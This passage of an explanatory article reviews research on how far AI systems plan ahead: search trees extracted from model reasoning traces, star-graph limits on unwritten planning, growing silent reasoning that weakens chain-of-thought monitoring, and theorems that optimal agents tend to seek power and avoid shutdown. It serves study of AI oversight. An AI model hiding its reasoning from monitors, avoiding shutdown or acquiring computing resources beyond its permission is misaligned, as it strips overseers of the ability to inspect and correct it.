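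Success at long puzzles is only indirect evidence of lookahead. The network that Lin and colleagues studied, playing without external search, solved 99.6% of puzzles with checkmate in one move, 89.0% with checkmate in three and 70.7% with checkmate in five. A checkmate in five takes nine plies, two more than the longest line in which Cruz found any trace of lookahead. This newer network may look further ahead, or it may recognise a promising first move without working out how the line ends. The scores don't show which, just as a person's moves don't show how far ahead they looked.

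The Sokoban plans are longer, but a step in Sokoban is much smaller than a ply in chess. Taufeeque and colleagues found some channels that predict moves more than ten steps ahead, but many of those steps may only continue along a corridor, with nothing to decide and no opponent to interfere. The network works on several routes in parallel, but these are mostly parts of one plan, with a route for each box. They count as breadth only when they are alternatives for the same box.

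In Sokoban, unlike in the chess studies, researchers have a direct way to change how far a plan reaches. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, the network could hold longer routes in place, and it solved a 40-by-40 level.

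## Do language models act on the lookahead they write down?

In the one game where researchers have tested this directly, language models mostly did not act on the lookahead they wrote down. The models sometimes described lines several plies long, but the board position after a single move predicted their choices better. Deleting the later steps from their reasoning rarely changed what they played. The tests used models that are at least about a year old, and they don't show whether the models ignored their lookahead or had already condensed it into a judgment. Newer models can solve planning problems that take hundreds of steps, although a long plan doesn't always need a deep search.

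### From text to search tree

Many language models write a reasoning trace, in which they work through a problem before answering. Researchers can analyse a trace much as they would a record of a chess player thinking aloud. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, by Sixing Chen and colleagues, analyses traces for four-in-a-row, the game that van Opheusden and colleagues used to estimate how far ahead people look.

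Chen and colleagues held a tournament between 27 models. Each pair played four games, 1,404 in total. Models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 returned only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers the 14 models with complete traces, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. The 14 models produced 9,696 traces.

GPT-5 then turned each trace into a search tree by listing every move explicitly considered in the trace and placing each reply under the move it answered. The hard part was telling considered moves apart from descriptions of the board. A simple program that picked out every named square found 18.1 squares per trace, while a human reader found only 6.3 considered moves per trace.

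To check the trees GPT-5 extracted, a human annotator drew trees by hand for 140 traces, ten from each model. The two sets had an average similarity of 0.956, where 1 means identical, on a measure from *ReJump*, which turns traces of general problem-solving into trees. They agreed on the length of the deepest line in 98.6% of traces, on the number of first moves in 87.9%, and on the whole tree in 75.0%. GPT-5 found 158 moves at the third ply or beyond and the annotator found 164, so the extraction did not make the trees look much shallower than they were.

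### Many first moves, few replies

In the hand-drawn trees, the average trace contained 5.7 first moves, 1.3 replies by the opponent and 1.2 later moves. At least three-quarters of the first moves had no reply under them. Across the 14 models, the average length of the deepest line ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies, with a mean of 1.78.

Models that built larger trees won more often. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B at medium and high reasoning effort, and it built larger trees and won more at high effort. Only the amount of reasoning differed, so the extra reasoning probably caused the improvement, but the comparison doesn't show whether breadth or depth was responsible.

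Chen and colleagues predicted each model's win rate from both its breadth at the first ply and the depth of its deepest line. Breadth had a clear positive effect (coefficient 0.075, p = 0.0025). Depth had no detectable effect once they controlled for breadth (−0.015, p = 0.82).

The evidence for breadth is fairly convincing, but the evidence for depth is weak. There were only 14 models, and those that searched wider also tended to search deeper. The p-value for depth implies a standard error of roughly 0.065, so the data are compatible with a benefit from depth as large as the one from breadth. Few of the models searched deep enough to show how much depth might help.

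### Four ways to use a tree

A model can write out a line of play that has no effect on the move it chooses. Chen and colleagues therefore compared four backup rules, each a different account of how a model uses its search tree to choose a move.

Suppose a model's reasoning trace covers two first moves, A and B. Move A builds a threat, and the position right after it scores 4. The trace includes two replies by the opponent to A, which leave positions worth −6 and 3. Move B scores 1, and the trace includes one reply to it, which leaves a position worth 0. A third legal move, C, scores 5 but is not in the trace. In the table, h is the score of the position right after a move, and γ is a discount factor that sets the weight of later positions.

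| Backup rule | Value of a first move | A | B | C | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree | lowest value among the replies, or h if there are none | −6 | 0 | not scored | B |
| Myopic | h | 4 | 1 | not scored | A |
| Discounted | (1 − γ) × h + γ × lowest value among the replies | 4 − 10γ | 1 − γ | not scored | A if γ is below 1/3, B if above |
| No tree | h, for every legal move | 4 | 1 | 5 | C |

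On longer lines, the full-tree and discounted rules alternate between taking the lowest and highest values, as in minimax backup. A first move without replies keeps its own score. The discounted rule equals the myopic rule when γ is 0 and the full-tree rule when γ is 1.

Each rule then converts values V into probabilities:

P(move) = e^V(move) ÷ sum of e^V over all the moves scored

In the example, the myopic rule gives move A a probability of about 95%, and the full-tree rule gives it about 0.2%. Comparing the probabilities each rule gives to a model's actual moves over hundreds of turns shows which rule describes that model best. The scores came from the same kind of pattern-counting evaluation function as in the human model, with weights fitted to each language model's own moves.

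The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough usable traces. On turns where only one of the two was correct, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. All the rules that used the tree beat the no-tree rule, so the list of candidate moves did matter. The list helped most with models that considered only a few first moves, because being on a short list made a move much more likely to be chosen.

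To check whether their evaluation function had biased the result, Chen and colleagues replaced it with a more general one that counts every mix of pieces in each line of four squares. The myopic rule still fitted better for every model, but γ was no longer near zero for three of them. It was 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. A γ of 0.44 is large enough to change the choice from A to B in the example above, although Chen and colleagues describe these weights as small.

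The comparison may also be unfair to the full-tree rule. A position usually looks better just after a player's own move than after the opponent's best reply. Most first moves in these trees have no replies, so the full-tree rule lowers the scores of the few that do. If a model looks furthest into the moves it is inclined to play, the rule will predict its choices badly even if the model uses what it finds. Chen and colleagues showed that their method can distinguish simulated players that follow the two rules exactly, but this bias could still affect the results for real traces.

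### Deleting the lookahead

Chen and colleagues' deletion experiment doesn't depend on any evaluation function. They cut paragraphs out of a finished trace, gave the model the edited version as if it were its own reasoning, and recorded whether it played a different move. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had labelled each paragraph with the first move it belonged to and the plies it discussed. They always deleted the final decision as well, so that the model could not copy its earlier answer.

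The results for Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking were as follows.

| Text deleted | Moves that changed |
|---|---|
| Final decision only | 2.1% |
| Final decision and the largest rejected branch | 1.2% |
| Final decision and the whole chosen branch | 32.0% |
| The same, with paragraphs about the first move alone put back | 4.1% |
| The same, with paragraphs about the opponent's replies also put back | 3.7% |

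Deleting the chosen branch changed 38.8% and 60.2% of moves in two other models, so the reasoning does affect the choice. The text about the first move accounts for nearly all of the effect, since adding the opponent's replies made almost no further difference.

But a paragraph about the first move can contain the result of looking further. A model might work through three plies and then write that a certain square wins. That sentence names only the first move, so it would count as first-step text and be put back. The model could then choose correctly from that conclusion without seeing the steps behind it. The experiment shows that the model doesn't need to reread its lookahead, but the lookahead could still have had an influence when the model first wrote it.

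The myopic rule's success counts against this alternative, because if the verdicts had been based on real lookahead, the full-tree rule should have predicted better. But that evidence has the bias described above. Together, the two results make it likely that these models gave later plies little weight in this game, though not necessarily zero.

The model also had to answer immediately after the cut, without reasoning again. In the last row of the table, the only paragraphs restored are those that discuss the opponent's replies and nothing else, so the experiment did not separately test what third and later plies add.

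The results limit what overseers can infer from reading a model's traces. Chen and colleagues point out that a trace can contain a structured search that did not determine the decision. If a trace followed a harmful course of action several steps ahead, that would be evidence that the model had found it, but weaker evidence that the model acted because of its payoff.

### Why write lookahead and not use it?

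Chen and colleagues suggest three explanations. The models may be unable to carry values back through a tree when its parts are scattered across a long text. They may have learned to respond to obvious threats instead of comparing where each line of moves leads. Or they may be right to distrust their own predictions, which would fit Jiang and colleagues' finding that a planner with a faulty model can do better by looking less far ahead.

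Some evidence supports the first explanation. Kang, Teh and Lee (2026), in *LinTree*, trained a small language model to search for solutions to three kinds of puzzle: stacking blocks, finding a way through a grid, and a two-box version of Sokoban. The model could see everything it had already tried, but it did not reliably beat an ordinary best-first search in which the same language model scored one possible step at a time without seeing the history.

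Kang and colleagues suspected that the model was losing track of where it was in the search, because its traces rarely indicated which earlier position they were returning to when they switched lines. They trained a second version on the same searches, but labelled each step with the position it branched from. This version solved more puzzles with less searching than both the unlabelled version and the best-first search. The puzzles had no opponent and the model had only 0.6 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to large models playing games. It does show that a model can make poor use of its search history even when the full history is in its context.

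The limitation is unlikely to be built into the transformer design. *Internal Tree Search Execution in Transformers* constructs transformers that carry out simple tree searches by themselves, including backtracking. The chess networks that Jenner and colleagues studied, also transformers, learned in training to pass information about a later move back to the first one. Language models may have had too little training that rewards using the lookahead they write down to choose their first move.

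The explanation based on distrust remains untested. Researchers could test it by checking how often a model correctly describes positions at later plies, and whether models that describe them more accurately give them more weight.

### Are people really so different?

Chen and colleagues contrast their figure of 1.78 plies for language models with the four to six plies that van Opheusden's team estimated for people playing the same game. The two figures measure different things. The human estimate comes from a model fitted to people's moves and may be too high. The language model figure counts only what the models wrote, so it would miss any unwritten planning, although *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* also finds a short horizon in models' internal activations.

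Van Opheusden's players also had time to practise, while the language models received the rules and the current board each turn. Beginners may be a better comparison, and Collins and colleagues found that they play much like a one-step model. A fairer test would have people think aloud while playing four-in-a-row and apply the same extraction method to what they say.

All of this evidence comes from one small game, in which many mistakes are visible immediately. A player who fails to block three in a row loses on the next move, so it is sensible to check many squares briefly.

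### Choosing one step at a time

In other tasks, the best first step initially looks worse than the alternatives. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that step-by-step reasoning does badly on such tasks because it amounts to a greedy policy, which always takes the step with the best immediate score.

They tested this on questions that an agent answers by following links through a database of facts. To find where a book's author was born, for example, the agent could go from the book to its author, then to a town. The agent could see the available links and where they led, and a route to the answer always existed. They also identified traps, which were first steps that scored well but led away from the answer or made the route much longer.

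The agents differed only in how they chose steps. The single-step agent took the link with the best score. Beam search kept the eight partial routes with the highest total scores. The lookahead agent simulated two steps for each option before choosing. The team's own method, FLARE, simulated many routes of up to three steps, had a language model judge each route as a whole, and used those judgments to score the possible first steps. It planned again after each real step.

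| Method | Fell into a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 71.5% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 74.7% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 83.2% |

The last column averages the scores on three sets of questions. Looking one step further cut the trap rate by more than half. Beam search, which keeps more routes, raised the trap rate but still answered more questions correctly than the single-step agent. When the team forced every agent to start with a correct step, the differences in performance disappeared.

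A short proof shows why a wide search can fail. Suppose a beam search keeps B routes, and the first step offers B + 1 decoys that each score 1 and one good option that scores 0 but leads to a large reward on the next step. The search keeps only decoys and drops the good option, however large B is. A planner that looks one step past the immediate result, which counts here as a search-tree depth of two, finds the reward and picks the good option.

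More depth only moves the problem further away. Wang and colleagues prove that for a planner that counts the rewards of the next k steps, in a task of H steps, there are tasks where it falls short of the best possible total by at least:

largest single reward × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. In a 25-step task, a planner that counts two steps can miss eight rewards, and one that counts five can miss four. In these worst cases, each reward lies just beyond the planner's horizon.

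These proofs apply to any agent whose scores leave out later consequences, but they don't show that language models are such agents. If a model's immediate scores already accounted for later consequences, as accurate stored values do, its greedy choices would be sound. Wang and colleagues assume that reasoning works greedily, whereas Chen and colleagues investigated whether it does.

The experiments also favour explicit search, because the agents could simulate each step without error. FLARE succeeded 77.8% of the time on household tasks in a text-based simulator, such as finding and moving objects. A model trained by reinforcement learning that reasoned before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time. Training can apparently provide much of the benefit of explicit search, at least on familiar kinds of task.

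Breadth predicted winning in four-in-a-row but did not prevent traps in the database. The two studies measure breadth differently, as the four-in-a-row study counts the first moves considered and the database study counts the partial routes kept. The tasks also differ. Considering more options helps when a planner can recognise a good one immediately, such as a square that blocks a threat. If a good option looks bad at first, the planner has to look further ahead to recognise it.

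### Newer models and longer plans

Wang tested versions of Llama 3 and GPT-4o, which are well behind today's best models. No published study appears to have repeated the tree extraction or the deletion experiment on the leading models of late 2026, but some studies have measured how well more recent models plan.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems from eight areas, such as delivering packages and stacking blocks. A program checked every plan, and the models could not use tools. In the updated results, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, more than the 234 solved by the best specialised planning program. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-3.5 solved none. With all meaningful names replaced by random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

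Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729, but a long plan may need little search. In the block-stacking problems, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch. This method works for any number of blocks and doesn't require comparing alternative futures. Corrêa and colleagues found that the models did especially well on types of problem with repetitive patterns of action. In Sokoban, where mistakes can be irreversible, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 problems and the best planning program solved 22.

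GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps but failed on Rubik's Cubes that needed far fewer moves, which also shows that a model can write long plans without being able to look far ahead. *CubeBench* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave it scrambled cubes without any solving program. When it received the cube's state as text, it solved 75% of those that needed one to four moves. It solved none of those that needed eight or more, and neither did any other model in the test.

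## How far ahead can language models plan without writing it down?

In early 2026, the best language models could plan about five to eight steps ahead without writing anything down, on a task that rules out shortcuts. Models that learned to write out each step managed 20 steps. Larger models could handle more branches, but size helped much less with planning further ahead. The strongest models of late 2026 do much more unwritten reasoning, so they can probably plan further, but no published study appears to have repeated the test on them.

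The limit on how far a model can plan without writing matters to anyone who oversees an AI agent by reading its reasoning trace. If a harmful strategy takes more steps than the model can plan silently, the model has to write some of them down, where a reader could notice them.

### A railway map with one right answer

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured latent planning with star graphs. A star graph has a central node and several branches, each a chain of nodes that never meets the others again. The model receives a list of the links between nodes in random order, along with the central node and a target node at the end of one branch. It has to name the first node after the centre on the path to the target.

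Suppose the central station is number 7 and the map has three branches.

| Branch | First station | Second station | Last station |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 18 | 2 |
| C | 14 | 6 | 11 |

The model sees only the links 3–9, 7–5, 6–11, 18–2, 7–12, 14–6, 5–18, 12–3 and 7–14. If the destination is 2, the right answer is 5. The model can't tell this from station 5 alone, because 12, 5 and 14 each have one link to the centre, 7, and one link outwards, the branches are equally long, and the numbers are random. It has to find that 2 links to 18, that 18 links to 5, and that 5 links to 7. Xu and colleagues count this as three steps, one for each link. Following all the branches outwards at once would also take three steps.

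Branches with only two stations would be too easy, because the answer would always be the station next to the destination. Each station beyond the second adds another link to trace. The model has to answer immediately, so it must trace every link within one forward pass, a single run through its layers.

A model that guesses is right half the time with two branches but only a tenth of the time with ten. Xu and colleagues therefore rescaled accuracy for a map with k branches:

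skill = (accuracy − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

Guessing gives a skill of 0 and perfect play gives 1. They tested models on maps with two, three, four, five and ten branches, and credited a model with a given depth if its skill there was clearly above 0 for at least one of these branch counts. This standard is generous because a model can meet it and still make many mistakes.

### Three steps, five steps, seven steps

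Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) had found that transformers failed completely at this task. Xu and colleagues trained one small transformer from scratch and fine-tuned five language models (trained existing models further) on the task. Each training run used maps of a single depth and gave the model only the correct first station, not the full route.

| Model | Training maps | Most steps | Most branches at that depth |
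|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | 10 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | 10 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 10 |

The small transformer has eight layers. A version with 32 layers still failed at four steps, so a shortage of layers doesn't explain the failure.

Near the limit, success seems to depend partly on luck. At five steps, Qwen 3-32B learned the task almost perfectly with four or five branches but not at all with two, three or ten. GPT-4o learned it with every number of branches except four. A model might therefore have succeeded at six steps with more training runs or, in GPT-4o's case, more than 100 training maps. Xu and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, but note that extra data did not help the open models past their limits.

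OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so the team put solved examples in the prompt and switched off the model's hidden reasoning. GPT-5.4 reached seven steps. At six steps, it was right 83% of the time with two branches and 42% of the time with ten. Every other model did at least as well after fine-tuning as from examples, so seven is probably a lower bound for GPT-5.4.

Xu and colleagues also trained models to write out the route from the destination back to the centre before answering. These models solved 20-step maps, the longest the team tried, after only 20 training updates. The task is therefore easy for a model that can write down its steps.

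### More branches, but few extra steps

Qwen 2.5-7B has more than 4,000 times as many parameters as the small transformer. It could handle ten branches, compared with the small transformer's five, but it also failed at four steps. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o almost perfectly solved maps with ten branches of five stations, which have 51 stations in all. It failed on maps with two branches of six stations, which have only 13, so the size of the map was clearly not what stopped it.

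Branches and steps cause different problems because they disrupt different stages of learning. In the first stage, a model learns to name any station next to the centre, which is no better than guessing. In the second, it either learns the whole task quite suddenly or starts to memorise the training maps. With ten branches, the small transformer never got past the first stage, whereas the larger models always did. With too many steps, every model got stuck at the second stage.

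But a planner can solve a map with more branches without searching more broadly, because it can work backwards from the destination along a single route and never compare the branches. The small transformer seems to have learned to do this. When it solved maps with three or more branches, its attention was concentrated on the links between the destination and the centre, and moved backwards along them from layer to layer. So these results show that larger models can find one route on a map with more branches, but not that they weigh more options without writing them down.

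### Finding a strategy and carrying it out

Some models could carry out longer plans than they could have learned from direct training. After fine-tuning on five-step maps alone, the best models also solved maps with up to eight steps, even though models trained on six-, seven- or eight-step maps never did better than guessing.

Xu and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between discovering a strategy and executing it. Suppose a model has learned to trace three links of a five-link route. It arrives at a station on the right branch but still can't name the first station, so it scores no better than a model that guesses. Only the complete procedure improves the score, so training gives the model little help in finding it. Once a model has the procedure, it only has to repeat the same operation to trace a longer route.

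Execution also has limits. When the fine-tuned models failed on longer maps, they often named a later station on the correct branch instead of the first, as if they had run out of steps on the way back. Such mistakes made up 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors.

Models discover how to plan much more easily when they train on easy cases first. Xu and colleagues report that Saparov and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on a mixture of shallow and deep problems, and that these models planned almost perfectly for at least 15 steps in a single forward pass. A model can learn the short routes first and then extend the same procedure one link at a time. The transformer design therefore allows much deeper latent planning than the star-graph results suggest.

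It is debatable which of the two experiments better resembles the training of a commercial model. Xu and colleagues regard the mixture of depths as artificial help, but textbooks, program code and puzzle books also mix easy problems with hard ones, so a language model may get similar help from ordinary data. However, GPT-5.4 had already learned from a vast amount of such data, and it reached only seven steps on this task, far short of 15.

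### How much do models plan in ordinary text?

The star-graph task forces a model to plan ahead. Ordinary writing rarely does, and models seem to plan much less when they write it.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for latent planning. A model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, and the representation must also shape the words before that word. The second condition excludes cases where a later word is merely predictable. For example, if a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could read many of the coming numbers from its activations, although the task requires no planning.

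One test of whether a model plans ahead uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". To write "an" correctly, the model must already have settled on "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models studied in detail, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The two smallest always wrote "a".

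Hanna and Ameisen found that the models have internal features representing words such as "accountant". Removing these features made the models worse at choosing "an". Where a model had failed, making the features five times as strong greatly improved its choices. This is good evidence of planning, but the planned word is only one or two words away.

Rhyming poems require a longer plan, because the writer has to choose words that lead to the rhyme at the end of the line. Earlier researchers had found this planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a line ending in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" before it wrote the next line, and changing that representation altered both the rhyme and the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen found that the Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme ahead of time but seldom planned the rest of the line to fit it.

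Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for where such plans form. They measured distance in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model writes one at a time. In general text, probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. In rhyming couplets, the rhyme also came about eight tokens after the line break, but in the largest models probes predicted it much more accurately from the activations at the break.

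Most models did not use that information. Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B then switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of its completions, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two relied throughout on the last word of the first line, which they could look back at when they needed a rhyme. The estimate for Gemma comes from only five pairs of poems (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%), but the difference between the models is still clear. The Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma, so size alone doesn't determine where a plan forms. The experiment shows only that Gemma stored the rhyme it needed, which is much less than planning a sequence of words.

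Models also plan little beyond the next step when they write a reasoning trace. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations at each point in the trace. In one task, the model had to say whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probes did no better than guessing until the model had counted the last digit, when their accuracy rose above 90%. On easier questions, the probes could predict the answer somewhat from early activations, but they became reliable only near the end of the trace.

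These probes measure what models do when they are free to write, and a model that can write out its count doesn't need to count in advance. But in this task the models also scored close to chance when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, so a lack of ability probably explains part of the result.

### Does the ceiling still hold?

Frontier models now do much more reasoning without writing it down. On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind the warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected.

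One of these properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning. According to AISI figures reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any working, maths problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The earlier models AISI had tested managed problems of about six minutes at most.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks. "No-CoT" means without a chain of thought, or reasoning trace. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. The researchers think Astra's horizon without a trace is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with three minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5.

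This estimate is very uncertain because Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the 37 tests. Fitting a curve to the short-answer tests alone gives a horizon of two and a half hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary tests, with tasks of two to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. The increase over GPT-5.5 is more certain than either figure because Astra also did better on most of the individual tests.

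We can't convert minutes of human work into steps of lookahead. A hard maths problem may take a student 40 minutes because the right idea is difficult to spot, while a model that recognises the type of problem may need only a few steps. The individual tests are more informative about planning.

| Test, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of up to ten look-ups | 63% | 100% |
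| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Tower of London | 37% | 70% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% |

In a chain of look-ups, each answer is the starting point for the next look-up. The Tower of London is a psychological test of planning in which a person rearranges balls on pegs. KenKen is a number puzzle like sudoku, with added arithmetic.

The look-up test is the closest to a star graph, because solving a star graph backwards also means following a chain of links. Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten links, two more than the longest route that any model solved in the star-graph experiments. This suggests that the limit on execution has risen, but the test doesn't show how far because Astra never failed. The evidence on discovery is weaker, because the model is given the procedure in a look-up question, while in a star graph it has to work out that it should start from the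 destination.

Among the other tests, Astra improved greatly on chess puzzles and the Tower of London, where a player has to think several moves ahead. It remained poor at sudoku and KenKen, where a solver often has to try a number, follow the consequences and go back. Silent reasoning may therefore have improved more for following one sequence of steps than for trying several and dropping the bad ones, but the tests differ in too many ways to be sure.

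It is therefore no longer safe to assume that the strongest models can plan only seven or eight steps ahead. Researchers could check whether this limit holds for Astra, without access to its weights, by giving it the same solved star graphs that Xu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4.

Where a ceiling on silent planning holds, it applies to a single forward pass, and a model makes a new pass for every token it writes. An agent that can silently plan seven steps ahead could take one step and then plan seven ahead again. By repeating this, it could work through a much longer strategy, as long as the early steps looked worthwhile when it could plan only seven steps ahead.

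### Why unwritten reasoning is increasing

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Jeffrey Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without writing their reasoning down when their base model has a lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. draganover (2026) reaches the same conclusion about perplexity in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. Developers already try to lower perplexity because it makes models more capable, so models are likely to keep getting better at unwritten reasoning even if nobody aims for it.

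This seems to conflict with the star-graph results, in which much larger models gained only a few steps. One possible explanation is that better text prediction helps models recognise problems and do more within each step, without adding many steps. Another is that the architecture changed. As draganover notes, press reports describe GPT-6 Astra as a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Looping allows more operations in sequence without any writing. Redwood Research has proposed that developers disclose a measure of this capacity, called opaque serial depth.

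More capacity alone did not help the small transformer, which still failed at four steps even with 32 layers. Looping might help more than adding layers, because each layer in an ordinary transformer has its own weights and must learn separately how to trace a link. A looped transformer reuses the same layers, so it can learn the operation once and repeat it. The Sokoban network described earlier also runs its layers repeatedly, and it forms plans more than ten steps long. Nobody appears to have tested whether looping raises the limit on star graphs.

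Models can also perform better when given text that contains no reasoning. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to each question raised Astra's score on competition maths from 77% to about 89%. The numbers let the model do more computation, but a person reading them would learn nothing about how it solved the problem.

### Teaching models to plan silently

Some training methods deliberately add hidden lookahead. One teaches a model to write out its steps, then removes the written steps a few at a time until the model does all the work internally. When Xu and colleagues tried this on their small transformer, it went from three silent steps to six on maps with two branches, but the method did not fully work on more complicated maps. Another method, Coconut, feeds a model's internal state back into it in place of a written word, so the model can take extra steps that nobody can read.

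Xu and colleagues point out that such methods require the developer to know in advance what computation to teach, and that leading developers mostly do not train their models this way. If they did, the difficulty of discovering strategies without written reasoning would offer much less protection. A model could easily discover a strategy in its written reasoning, and further training could then teach it to carry out that strategy without writing it down. The model would still be limited by how many steps it can execute this way, but small transformers have already managed 15 on simple graphs.

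## Does looking further ahead make power-seeking the better choice?

Looking further ahead can make power-seeking the better choice, because power usually takes time to gain and its benefits come later. Mathematical work on ideal planners supports a general version of this by showing that for most goals, in a technical sense of "most", the best course of action keeps options open and avoids shutdown. But this work doesn't show that a planner with limited search would find such a course of action, or that training would give an AI a goal for which it is best.

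### A detour that doubles the reward

Suppose an AI agent can run an analysis now on the computers it has, for a reward of 100. It could also spend n steps getting access to more computers and then run a better analysis for a reward of 200. With a discount factor of γ, the later reward is worth 200γⁿ now, so the detour is worth taking only if:

γ > 2^(−1/n)

The table gives this threshold for detours of different lengths, and the threshold for a detour that multiplies the reward by ten.

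| Length of detour | Discount factor needed if the reward doubles | Discount factor needed if it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| 20 steps | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 100 steps | 0.993 | 0.977 |

A patient agent may still choose the immediate reward if it doesn't search far enough ahead. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent would value the five-step detour at about 190, almost twice the immediate reward. But if its search stops after three steps and its evaluation function assigns no value to computers, the search finds no reward on the detour, so the agent runs the analysis at once. An evaluation function that assigned value to computers could make up for the short search, much as a stored value does in plan-until-habit.

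The arithmetic can show that power is worth having, but not that a harmful way of getting it is best. The arithmetic is the same whether the agent asks an administrator for access or steals a password.

### From one goal to most goals

More computers help with this particular goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked whether power helps with most goals. They represent a goal as a reward function, which gives every state a reward, and define an agent's power in a state s as:

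power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of [value of the best policy from s − reward at s]

Because this definition of power averages over goals, it measures an agent's ability to achieve a range of them. Turner and colleagues subtract the reward at s because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

If each state's reward is drawn at random, evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that must stay in one state forever, as after a shutdown, has a power of 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two rewards averages 2/3.

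The main argument works by counting goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates it with the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Two of them make death the best outcome, and four make one of the fruits the best.

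Turner and colleagues extend this argument to any environment with a certain symmetry, in which swapping pairs of states turns every future available after going left into one available after going right. If a reward function makes going left better, swapping the rewards of those same pairs of states produces one that makes going right better. Going right is therefore better under at least as many of the rearrangements as going left.

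"Most reward functions" means only that, among all the ways of assigning any given reward function's rewards to different states, at least as many favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. Each way counts equally, although Turner and colleagues note that designers may be more likely to specify some than others. The result therefore does not predict which goals training will produce.

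### The role of the discount factor

When the futures match step by step, the result holds for every discount factor, but Turner and colleagues say such symmetries are hard to satisfy. Their main theorem requires a match only between the places where the agent could end up. It applies when the discount factor γ is 1, meaning that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future and ignores gains and losses on the way. Shutdown is a single end state and most environments have many others, so avoiding shutdown is best under most reward functions.

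Turner and colleagues prove less for γ just below 1. They show that an action leading to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1, but they leave open whether such actions remain the best choice for most reward functions. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents with γ near 1 would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

A small example shows how much the discount factor can matter. Suppose an agent can shut down now or walk along a corridor of n states that leads to nine rooms, then stay in whichever room it likes best. Every state, including shutdown, has a random reward between 0 and 1, which the agent collects for each step it spends there. The chance that walking on is the better choice is:

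1/2 + γⁿ × (9/10 − 1/2)

Here 9/10 is the average of the best of nine random rewards, and 1/2 is the average of a single one.

| Discount factor | Corridor of 1 state | Corridor of 5 states | Corridor of 20 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 51% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 88% | 83% |

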